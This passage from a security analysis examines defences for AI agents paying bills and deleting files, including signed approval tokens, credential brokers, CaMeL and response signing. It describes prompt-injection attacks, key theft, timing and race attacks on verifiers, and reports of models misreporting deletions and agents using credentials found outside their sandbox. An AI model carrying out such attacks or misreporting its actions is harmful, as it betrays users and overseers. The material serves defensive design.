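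Deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it, so the middle row is closest to the harm a user would care about. But Leong chose that rule after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated. In 62% of the cases where a model deleted the containing folder, it also told the user, or implied, that the protected files were safe.

The October version drops several other claims because the records behind them are missing or don't add up, including a total of more than 256,000 trials. The many corrections are a good sign of Leong's candour, but they raise doubts about the original checking. Leong works alone, and no other person has replicated the results. A script compares the paper's numbers with the data, but when Leong deliberately changed the last digit of 3,513 numbers, it detected only 1,144 of the changes. AI agents recomputed many of the remaining numbers.

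This matters little for the 750 rejections, since any competent programmer could build the same check and expect the same outcome. Readers must take the 31 of 42 result more on trust, because the exact wording of the records affects how often a model obeys, and nobody else can examine that wording yet.

### Comparable tests

No other published test combines tagged records, tokens and real files in this way, but several have tested systems that check a call against what a policy allows. The AgentCap experiments by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao are larger than Leong's and use standard attacks. Unlike Leong, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran every task with and without their system, so they can attribute the drop in successful attacks to it.

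Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested a verifier called ScopeGate, which uses no HMAC. ScopeGate checks each call against lists and limits the operator has written, such as approved payout accounts and a maximum amount. Mellafe Zuvic is also an independent researcher, but has published the code.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks, but one of them had exposed a bug in an earlier version. That attack set the amount to NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programs use for invalid results. Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so the rule "refuse if the amount is above the limit" didn't refuse it. The corrected rule accepts only a finite number between zero and the limit.

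Mellafe Zuvic then tested ScopeGate against an attacker that could learn from its refusals. A language model, GLM-5.2, proposed 40 calls one after another and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised calls and all 9 malformed ones, and allowed the other two, which were harmless. Forty attempts by one model are a small sample, but Leong's verifier has not yet had this kind of test.

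*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a public competition in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden transfers. A program outside the model checked every transfer against a policy. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded, while all 1,911 attempts failed under the strictest one. *APort Vault* (2026), a later paper on the same competition, reports that nobody claimed the $5,000 prize for the strictest level.

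The participants mostly relied on persuasion. Of the 4,371 attacks in the later paper's collection, a simple classifier labelled 1,609 as claims of authority and 1,423 as direct requests for a transfer. Few participants seem to have looked for flaws in the checking program, which is where a skilled attacker would probably start.

The strictest policy also had a spending limit of $0 and permitted no actions, so it would have refused honest customers too and prevented the bookkeeper's firm from paying any invoices. The 1,911 failures therefore show that persuasion didn't get past the program, but not that the program can distinguish good payments from bad ones.

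## Attacks on the key, the token and the checking code

A skilled attacker may target the ordinary software around the model instead of the model itself. At the bookkeeper's firm, the attacker could steal a key, copy a token or find a mistake in the verifier, all without breaking HMAC.

### Stealing a key from the machine that holds it

Programs that run under the same user account can usually open the same files. If the issuer shares its account with other software, any malicious program under that account can read the signing key and approve payments without involving the agent or the bookkeeper.

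Such programs often arrive inside a dependency, a package that other software relies on. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that in 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also used AI command-line tools it found on those machines to search for secrets. In AI laboratories' own tests, agents have also found credentials outside their sandbox and used them without any attacker's help.

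Running the issuer under a separate account or on a separate machine removes the easiest route to the key. A hardware key offers more protection because malware can't copy it, but malware on the same machine may still request signatures from the hardware. Ganesan proposes, but hasn't yet fully built, a signing program that signs only for processes it started. He concedes that this check is weaker on systems that can't reliably trace a process's origin, so high-risk actions also need a person's approval.

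Keys also leave well-protected machines through routine maintenance. When the issuer crashes, the operating system may save its memory, including the signing key, to a file, and a monitoring tool may upload that file to an outside company. A nightly backup may copy the key file to storage that more people can read. The firm can turn off memory dumps for the issuer and exclude the key file from backups. If the firm used a key service that never releases the key, neither the memory dump nor the backup would contain it.

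Logs are a particular problem for services that expect the key in the web address, such as FRED, the economic database in the Corvic test, because many servers log every address they receive. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing such keys from logs, along with authorisation headers, cookies and signed links. The logs should keep the connector's name and the policy decision, so an investigator can still work out what happened.

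### Why a broker concentrates the risk

A broker stores keys together that would otherwise be spread out, so a single break-in can expose them all. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this risk in routers, which pass an agent's requests to several model providers. A router picks an account from a pool, attaches that account's key and relays the answer. Every prompt, response and tool result passes through it in readable form.

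LiteLLM is an open-source program of this kind. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code appears to have searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, then sent them encrypted to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their build process.

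Version 1.82.8 also installed a type of file that Python can execute whenever it starts. An issuer sharing that Python installation could therefore have run malicious code even if it never used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but its warning covers anyone who installed the software during a window of more than five hours. It told affected users to replace every secret on their systems. Its official container image was not affected because its build used fixed dependency versions and didn't pick up the new packages.

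Pinning versions also has a drawback, because old versions keep their flaws. After the attack, LiteLLM listed 1.82.6 as safe and released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, later announced in *Security Update* that both releases contained a different flaw, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.

This second flaw was in the code that checked callers' keys. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that the program inserted whatever the caller sent as a key into the text of a database query, so an attacker without a valid key could send database commands instead. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42208* warns that the attacker could read the router's database, possibly change it, and gain access to the credentials the router managed. Dholakia and Jaffer note that the effect depended on each installation's settings and network exposure.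 CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited on 8 May.

The bookkeeper's firm should therefore choose a small broker with few dependencies and make it unreachable from the internet. It should also keep the signing key on another machine. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the broker gets both the bank key and the means to forge approvals.

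### Getting the broker to give up a key

An attacker may be able to get the key without breaking into the broker, by steering the agent into sending a permitted request that makes the key come back in the response or go to the wrong server.

| Weakness | What has to go wrong | Defence | Did Kenney and colleagues test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoed headers | A permitted service returns the request it received, including the key | Allow only the necessary pages and remove keys from responses | Only with services that should receive no key |
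| Redirect | A permitted service points to another host, and the broker goes there with the key attached | Don't follow redirects, or drop the key and repeat the policy check | No |
| Misleading name resolution | The broker checks a host's name but connects to an address that the attacker chose | Verify the host's certificate and check the address actually used | No |
| Error message | The service or broker quotes a failed request, including the key | Return a fixed message without the request | No, they only rated the risk |
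| Compromised service | The attacker controls the permitted service itself | Use a separate key with few permissions for each service | No |

The echo services in the Corvic test were unrelated to the connector, so the test didn't cover a connector whose own service echoes requests. In that case, the vault would correctly add the key, and the service would send it back.

The owner of a domain controls which numeric network addresses its host names resolve to. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's name server first returns a harmless address, which passes the broker's check, and then returns an internal address for the connection. This shouldn't expose the bank key if the broker verifies certificates, since the attacker's server can't produce one for the bank's name. An internal service without encryption, such as a cloud metadata service, is an easier target. The attack also requires the broker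 to allow a domain that the attacker controls, so keeping the list of allowed hosts short reduces the risk.

A key in a web address, such as FRED's, can also leak through error messages. Many programs include the full address in these messages, so a failed connection could put the key in the agent's context window.

No broker setting protects a key from the service that legitimately receives it. If the attacker controls that service, the firm can only limit what the key permits and replace it once someone discovers the break-in.

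### Using a copied token

If the firm shows tokens to the model, an email containing a prompt injection can make the agent send a still-valid token to the attacker. The session check blocks the attacker only if the verifier identifies the session by something the attacker can't copy, such as a connection from the firm's private network.

A stronger method binds the token to a key that its holder never sends. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) does this for OAuth access tokens, which many web services use. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define the following steps:

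1. The client, here the agent's harness, creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short statement, called a proof, with the private key.
3. The authorisation server issues a token that works only with that public key.
4. For each request, the client signs a new proof. It covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
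5. The service checks the signature and confirms that the proof, the token and the request belong together.

Under DPoP, an attacker who copies only the token can't use it because they can't sign the required proof. DPoP requires a public-key signature for this proof and doesn't allow HMAC.

DPoP doesn't help when the attacker can use the private key without copying it. Fett and colleagues discuss malicious code in a web page, which can make the browser sign proofs, and see no feasible defence except keeping such code out. An agent's sandbox can't keep it out, because the sandbox exists to run code that a steered model may have written. The private key therefore has to stay outside the sandbox. Even then, a harness that signs every request from the sandbox will also sign the attacker's.

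Malicious code can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker along with the token. To prevent this, the service can require each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

A standard DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request. If the payee and amount are in the body, someone who intercepts an unused proof and its token could attach both to a different payment request to the same URL. Encryption normally prevents this, but a relay that decrypts the traffic could still intercept them. The firm's own tokens cover the payee and amount, so its verifier would reject the altered payment.

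DPoP also works only with services that support it. If the bank accepts an ordinary API key, the broker still holds a bearer token. Ganesan makes the same point about secret vaults in general.

### Same bytes, different meaning

The issuer and verifier may interpret the same bytes differently, for example when a record has two "path" fields or contains large numbers.

Suppose the issuer writes the account number 9007199254740993 as a JSON number. JavaScript, the language of most web pages, can't represent that integer exactly and rounds it to 9007199254740992. The approval page would show the bookkeeper the rounded number, while a payment program written in Python would use the original, and both programs would find the tag correct.

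This fault is more likely to misdirect a payment by accident than to help an attacker, who would need an account number very close in value to a genuine one. Duplicate fields are more dangerous because the attacker can choose both values. The issuer should write account numbers as text, and both programs should reject duplicate or unknown fields. Using the same parsing code in both also helps.

### One key for two jobs

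Suppose the firm used the same key to tag payment approvals and notes in the agent's memory, and the records had no field for their type. The memory program tags any note the agent saves, so a steered agent could save a note with the same bytes as a payment record and get back a valid payment approval.

A type field would prevent this, but separate keys are safer because they work even if a programmer forgets to check the field.

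### A target that changes after the check

Even if the verifier hashes a file just before deleting it, a short gap remains between the two steps. An agent that can write to the folder can use that gap to put the ledger in place of the duplicate. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Each token allows only one attempt, but the agent can keep swapping the two files in the hope that a swap falls between the hash and the deletion.

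To prevent this, the verifier can move the file to a folder that the agent can't access, compute the file's hash there, and delete the file only if the hash matches the record. If the agent swapped the files before the move, the hash won't match and the verifier puts the ledger back. This also protects against a symbolic link that the agent creates after the path check.

Payments can have the same problem without any files. If the record says only "Pay Harbour Stationery", the payment program has to look up the account when it pays. An attacker who changes the supplier list after the bookkeeper approves the payment can redirect the money. The record should therefore contain the account number she saw.

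A program can also act before the check runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this kind about Claude Code. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a code repository's settings file at startup and ran a command in it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed.

### Measuring how long a comparison takes

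An ordinary comparison of two tags may stop at the first byte that differs. A guess with a correct first byte then takes slightly longer to reject than one with a wrong first byte. An attacker who can measure the difference tries up to 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest and moves on to the second. For a 32-byte tag, this takes at most

32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses,

compared with 2²⁵⁶ possible tags.

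The timing difference is tiny, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays. If each guess took 10,000 measurements, the attack would need about 82 million requests, or just under a day at a thousand requests a second. Comparison functions that process several bytes at once make the attack harder.

The firm shouldn't rely on this difficulty, because the defence is simple. A constant-time comparison examines every byte before reporting whether any differed. Most programming languages provide one, such as compare_digest in Python's HMAC library. A limit on failed checks also stops the attack long before 82 million requests.

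### Routes around the verifier

The verifier can't protect an action that the agent can perform another way. If the agent can operate the bookkeeper's browser while she is logged in to the bank, it can pay through the bank's website without a token. A working code-execution tool would have provided a similar way around the verifier in Leong's sandbox.

An outside researcher told Anthropic about a way to steal files through Claude Cowork. Cowork's network proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

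Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination also allows everything an agent can do there. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to the API only if they carry the machine's own session token. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic notes that the established isolation software had worked and its own custom proxy had failed.

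The bookkeeper's firm can list every program and account that can move money or delete files, then try each one without a token. If an attempt succeeds, the firm has to close that route or put it behind the verifier.

### A relay that rewrites the model's answer

Even if every route to the bank goes through the verifier, the tool call that reaches the harness may not be the one the model wrote. Some users connect to a model through a third-party relay to save money or avoid regional restrictions. The connections on both sides of the relay are encrypted, but the relay decrypts each message and can change it before forwarding it.

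*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) examined 25 popular interactive AI applications and found that 23 let users supply their own credentials or connect to a different server. Those 23 could therefore use a relay, but the study's count doesn't measure how many people use one. The paper also cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, in which 9 inserted code into responses and another 17 accessed credentials that the researchers had planted. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) puts the latter number at 18.

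To measure the possible harm, Luo and colleagues set up their own relay and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After a model answered, the relay changed one field in the tool call, then had the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. They aimed to add a security flaw to working code without making its tests fail. They used real bugs in Django, a web framework, and APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

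| Measurement | Unaltered answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Django fixes that passed the public tests | 58.1% | 51.7% |
| Django fixes that failed a hidden security test | 10.5% | 69.0% |
| APPS solutions that passed the public tests | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Passing APPS solutions with weakened security | 0% | 99.7% |

The Django results come from only 12 bugs, tried with each model, and the paper's text gives the first figure as 61.0% instead of 58.1%. Luo and colleagues also say the public tests still passed in the 69.0% of cases, which can't be right because only 51.7% of the rewritten fixes passed those tests. The share that looked correct but was insecure must lie between about 21% and 52%. The APPS result is clearer, since nearly every solution that passed its tests had the weakness.

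Detectors that look for suspicious content caught few of the changes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector caught 30% of the changes in the APPS solutions and 9% in the Django fixes. The altered code was valid and looked normal, so it was hard to tell from the content that it came from the relay.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose that the model provider sign the parts of each response that the agent will act on. Their scheme, sign-c, uses public-key signatures over

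*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩.

Here *s* is the session, *t* the turn in the conversation, *q* the request, *c* the part of the response that the agent acts on, and *H* a hash function. The function κ produces a canonical form, which for a response contains the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. A relay can change the spacing or the order of fields without invalidating the signature, but changing an argument invalidates it.

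A small program next to the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. It already has the provider's public key and a rule that this provider signs every response, so it rejects any response whose signature the relay has removed. The relay can still block a response, but the user will notice.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of the 694 unaltered ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 17.8 seconds. In the AgentDojo tests with Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the success rate of rewriting attacks from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of its users' tasks under attack and 87.2% without an attack.

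These tests don't show how the scheme would work with a commercial provider, because the researchers ran the signing program themselves. They tested changes in spacing and field order, but not the reassembly of streamed answers or conversion between providers' formats. Real relays may do both, and either could make a genuine response fail the check. The version they tested also leaves ordinary text unsigned, so an agent that executes code from that text would need a signature that covers the text too.

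The bookkeeper's approval tokens protect against some of this. If the relay changes the payee before she approves, the page shows her the wrong account and she can refuse. If it changes the payee afterwards, the verifier rejects the payment. Actions that need no approval don't have this protection. Sign-c would stop the relay from changing those too, but it would also sign a harmful call that the model itself wrote after reading an injected email.

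## Harmful actions that carry a valid token

Suppose the firm has fixed every flaw in its keys, tokens and code, but its policy engine issues a token for any payment below $1,000. An email that looks like a supplier's reminder contains a hidden request to pay $900 to the attacker's account.

The agent proposes the payment, the issuer tags it, the verifier accepts the token, and the bank pays. The agent never sees a key, and every program works as specified.

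### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces this problem to an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in that folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

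The same folder contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

The compiler had one permission from the user and another from Tymshare, but could not specify which one to use for each file. According to Hardy, checking file names would not have worked well, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two permissions, but some programs needed more than two.

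Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

The firm's payment token is like a capability because it identifies and permits one payment. But the compiler is fixed code whose programmer decides once which capability goes with which output, while the agent makes that decision each time from a context window that mixes the bookkeeper's request with the email. An agent steered by the email can therefore use the firm's permission for the attacker's purpose.

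In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define when a program is free of such attacks. They relate this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence something that should depend only on trusted data. In the firm's case, the untrusted data is the account number in the email.

### Why a stronger tag doesn't help

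Let *r* be the record of the $900 payment. The bookkeeper may have wanted this payment, or the email may have caused it. If the record contains the same bytes in both cases, HMAC(*K*, *r*) is the same too, and so is the verifier's decision.

The attacker doesn't need to forge a tag for *r*, because the issuer computes it for them. A longer key, a public-key signature or a hardware module would make forgery harder but wouldn't prevent this attack. The issuer can treat the two cases differently only if it has information that differs between them before it tags the record.

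It matters who can get the issuer to sign. Leong tested a program that tagged a malicious record but had no power to issue deletion tokens. GPT-5.1 attempted the deletion in all 100 trials and GPT-5-nano in 62%, and the check outside the model blocked every attempt. When the runtime already held a suitable token, the models deleted the files in 31 of 42 trials. The firm should therefore keep the program that tags memory records separate from the one that issues payment tokens.

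### An upload to the attacker's own account

In the theft of files through Claude Cowork, a planted file supplied the attacker's own key. Claude used it to upload the user's files through the Files API, Anthropic's file storage service. The theft didn't involve any of the user's keys, and each control worked as designed.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the upload |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Claude read only the folder that the user had shared |
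| Keychain on the host | The user's credentials stayed there, but the attack didn't need them |
| Network proxy | The destination was Anthropic's API, which was on the allowlist |
| Anthropic's server | The key was valid, so the server stored the files in the account it belonged to |

Like the compiler, Claude combined permissions from two parties. The user had let it read the files, and the attacker's key let it store them elsewhere.

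The proxy that Anthropic added in response accepts only the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects a planted key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from another address.

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as granting access to every function of the service, not as a filter on destinations. If the bookkeeper's firm allows a file-sharing service because it stores invoices there, a steered agent could upload bank statements to a stranger's account on the same service. An entry for the bank's API may let the agent add payees as well as read balances.

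Kenney and colleagues recommend that a program outside the model check each request's method, path and tenant, as well as its host. The tenant is the customer whose account the request uses. In the Cowork case, a tenant check would have been enough.

Some functions have no such rule. Email, for example, is useful because it carries free text to other people. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a firm permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

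### Narrower scopes

The firm can limit what a steered agent may request. Kenney and colleagues advise separate identities for reading and writing. The agent could compare invoices with bank statements using a read-only credential, while the broker keeps the payment credential for tasks that need it. Then an email that arrives during a comparison can't cause a payment. Cowork offers a similar choice for folders, which can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

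Reading can still do harm if the agent has any way to send out what it has read. When the bookkeeper does ask the agent to pay bills, the payment credential is in use and the $900 request is within its scope. The permission table in Maloyan's AttestMCP has the same limitation.

Narrow scopes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If the bookkeeper asks a read-only agent to pay a bill, the agent can't do it until someone changes the settings. After a few such failures, the firm may be tempted to grant the broad credential permanently.

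### Payees and amounts that the user stated

The policy engine can also require the payee and the amount to appear in the bookkeeper's own authenticated messages. It would then allow a payment if the bookkeeper had written "Pay $900 to account 20417733", but reject one whose account number appears only in an email.

The rule has to check that the values belong to the same payment, as well as that each one appears. Suppose she gives the stationery supplier's account number in the morning and mentions later that the rent is $900. A check that only looks for both values would permit a $900 payment to the supplier. The rule also wouldn't prevent a payment to an account number she copied from a forged invoice.

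The larger problem is that the strict rule blocks the task. She asked the agent to pay this week's invoices so that she wouldn't have to type out the details, and the amounts are in the invoices. In one of Leong's tests, which sorted requests by their source, attack success fell from 18.5% to zero with every restriction in force, but the system also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool.

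The firm could relax the rule for amounts by accepting one from an invoice if it matched a purchase order, but still require the account to come from its supplier list. An injected email could then trigger a payment too early or for the wrong order, but the money would go to a genuine supplier, who could return it.

### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies such rules to every value the agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model sees only trusted text, mainly the user's request, and writes a short program to carry out that request. An interpreter runs the program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools.

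If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay Harbour Stationery's latest invoice, the privileged model might write this:

```
invoice = read_file("/shared/invoices/inv-1042.pdf")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = supplier_account("Harbour Stationery")
send_payment(account, amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden request to pay the attacker. The request can't add a second payment, because the privileged model never reads it and the program contains only one payment. But the hidden text can still make the quarantined model return a false total.

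The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments, in which "tainted" means that a value depends on untrusted data:

send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted)

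Under this rule, the interpreter would block payment of even a genuine invoice, because the amount comes from the file. If the firm allows tainted amounts below $1,000, a forged line in the invoice can raise a $90 bill to $990, although the money still goes to Harbour Stationery.

CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so its policies can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "Every payment must eventually have an entry in the ledger." CaMeLoT supports such rules by translating the program into a model of all its possible runs and checking the rule against that model before any tool runs. The model doesn't specify how many times a loop will repeat, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

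### What still gets past CaMeL

A program may contain branches, such as paying an invoice today if it is overdue and on Friday otherwise. Untrusted data can then determine which branch runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface, where the program needs branches for whatever might appear on the screen. Their programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for the simulated tasks in AgentDojo.

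These programs routinely included a step to close cookie notices. The researchers built an advertisement that looked like one, and clicking it took the agent to the attacker's website without adding a step to the program. The adapted agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL in each of three cooperating agents and asked them to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

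The database agent and the coordinating agent treated this text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately and hides the data from the privileged model.

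They tested both versions on 949 attacked tasks per model, without any policies on the data:

| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large improvements are for older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without help, so the test can't show any benefit for that model. The argument for using CaMeL with a recent model is that its restrictions don't depend on how the attacker words the injection. However, the restrictions work only if the code is correct, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can label a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

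CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent found out that it needed another step when the program could no longer be changed. The bookkeeper's agent would have this problem if an invoice referred to a separate credit note.

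*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a greater loss of usefulness. On newly generated attack cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which tries to remove injected text from the input, let 7.5% of attacks through and kept task completion at 90%. These percentages would all fit a test of 40 cases, where 2.5% is one attack, so the difference in security between the two defences is uncertain. The difference in task completion is too large to be due to chance.

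For now, CaMeL suits tasks with predictable steps, such as paying a fixed list of suppliers each week, much better than it suits open-ended work.

### Limits on volume

A limit of $1,000 per payment doesn't stop a steered agent from making fifty payments of $999 in a day. The firm can add a daily limit, which the verifier enforces across all sessions and tokens. The verifier has to check and update the day's total in one atomic operation, as it does with used tokens.

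Suppose the daily limit is *D* and resets at midnight, and the bookkeeper checks the bank statement at noon every *d* days. The time between two checks touches *d* + 1 calendar days, so an attacker can take at most

(*d* + 1) × *D*

before she has a chance to notice. With a limit of $3,000, that is $6,000 if she checks every day and $24,000 if she checks once a week.

Limits on volume do little against harm that takes only one action, such as a steered agent emailing out the customer list or deleting the ledger. The file server could move deleted files to a recovery folder for 30 days, but a firm can't recall an email in the same way.

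Legitimate work also varies in volume. If $12,000 in invoices falls due at the end of the month, the agent will stop after paying the first $3,000. An attacker could use up the limit to delay the firm's real payments.

### Asking the bookkeeper

A person can supply information that no rule contains, as when the bookkeeper knows whether the firm ordered any stationery. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for transfers, deletions, bulk exports, publication outside the company and changes to privileges.

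As with deletions, the approval page has to show the exact record that the issuer will tag, because a steered agent could write a misleading summary. The approver should also open the page on a device that the agent can't control, such as a phone, because an agent operating the browser could change the display or click "Approve" itself.

She is unlikely to recognise a wrong account number. The page can compare the number with the supplier list and show a warning such as "The firm has never paid this account", but the agent must not be able to edit that list.

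Anthropic also observed that users pay less attention to each approval request as the number of requests grows. It reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show whether users were careful, because most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. If 999 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of them. But if users approved 93% of requests without regard to the content, they would also approve about 93% of the harmful ones.

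One remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox in which it can work mostly without interruption, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. In auto mode, a classifier makes many of the remaining decisions. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The classifier still misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the model does more than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using it as one layer inside a sandbox.

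The person who approves must also understand the request. Many Cowork users are office workers who can't judge a shell command, and Anthropic gave that product fixed boundaries instead of relying on their approval. The bookkeeper would have the same problem if her agent asked to run a script, but she can judge a payee and an amount, so confirmation works better for payments.

The agent has to wait for each confirmation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that with frequent approval requests, a user can't start a large task and walk away. At ten seconds each, 200 separate deletions would take the bookkeeper more than half an hour. She could approve one exact list faster, but she might skim it.

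An approver who reads every word will still miss a good forgery. If an invoice has the right logo, a plausible amount and a note that the supplier has changed banks, the approval page will correctly show the details the approver expects. The firm needs a check outside the page, such as calling the supplier on a number the firm already had.

### Why isolation is still worthwhile

A steered agent can misuse the bank key without seeing it, but hiding the key still limits what the attacker can do afterwards.

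| | The attacker has copied the bank key | The attacker steers an agent behind the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Where they can use it | From any machine, if the bank accepts the key there | Only through the broker |
| What they can do | Anything the key permits | Only what the firm's policy and limits permit |
| How long it lasts | Until the firm replaces the key | Until the session ends or the firm revokes it |
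| What the firm's own log shows | Nothing, if the attacker contacts the bank directly | The session, token, payee and amount of each payment |
| What the firm must replace | The key, in every program that uses it | The session token |

The middle rows depend on the firm's settings. If the policy permits payments of any size to any account, a steered agent is nearly as dangerous as a stolen key. Similarly, in Kenney and colleagues' risk scores, moving credentials into a vault reduced the score for reuse of a long-lived token from 20 to 8, but made much less difference to the score for a connection with excessive privileges.

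The bookkeeper has to compare the log with the invoices to find a payment that has no invoice, because a log entry doesn't raise an alarm by itself. The token identifier shows which session the payment came from, and that session's records show which email the agent had read. The firm can then revoke the session, search for other payments to the same account and keep using the bank key.

Revoking the session doesn't bring back the $900. But with a daily limit of $3,000 and a check every day at noon, the firm can lose at most $6,000 before the bookkeeper has a chance to notice. With a stolen key, the attacker could empty the account before then.
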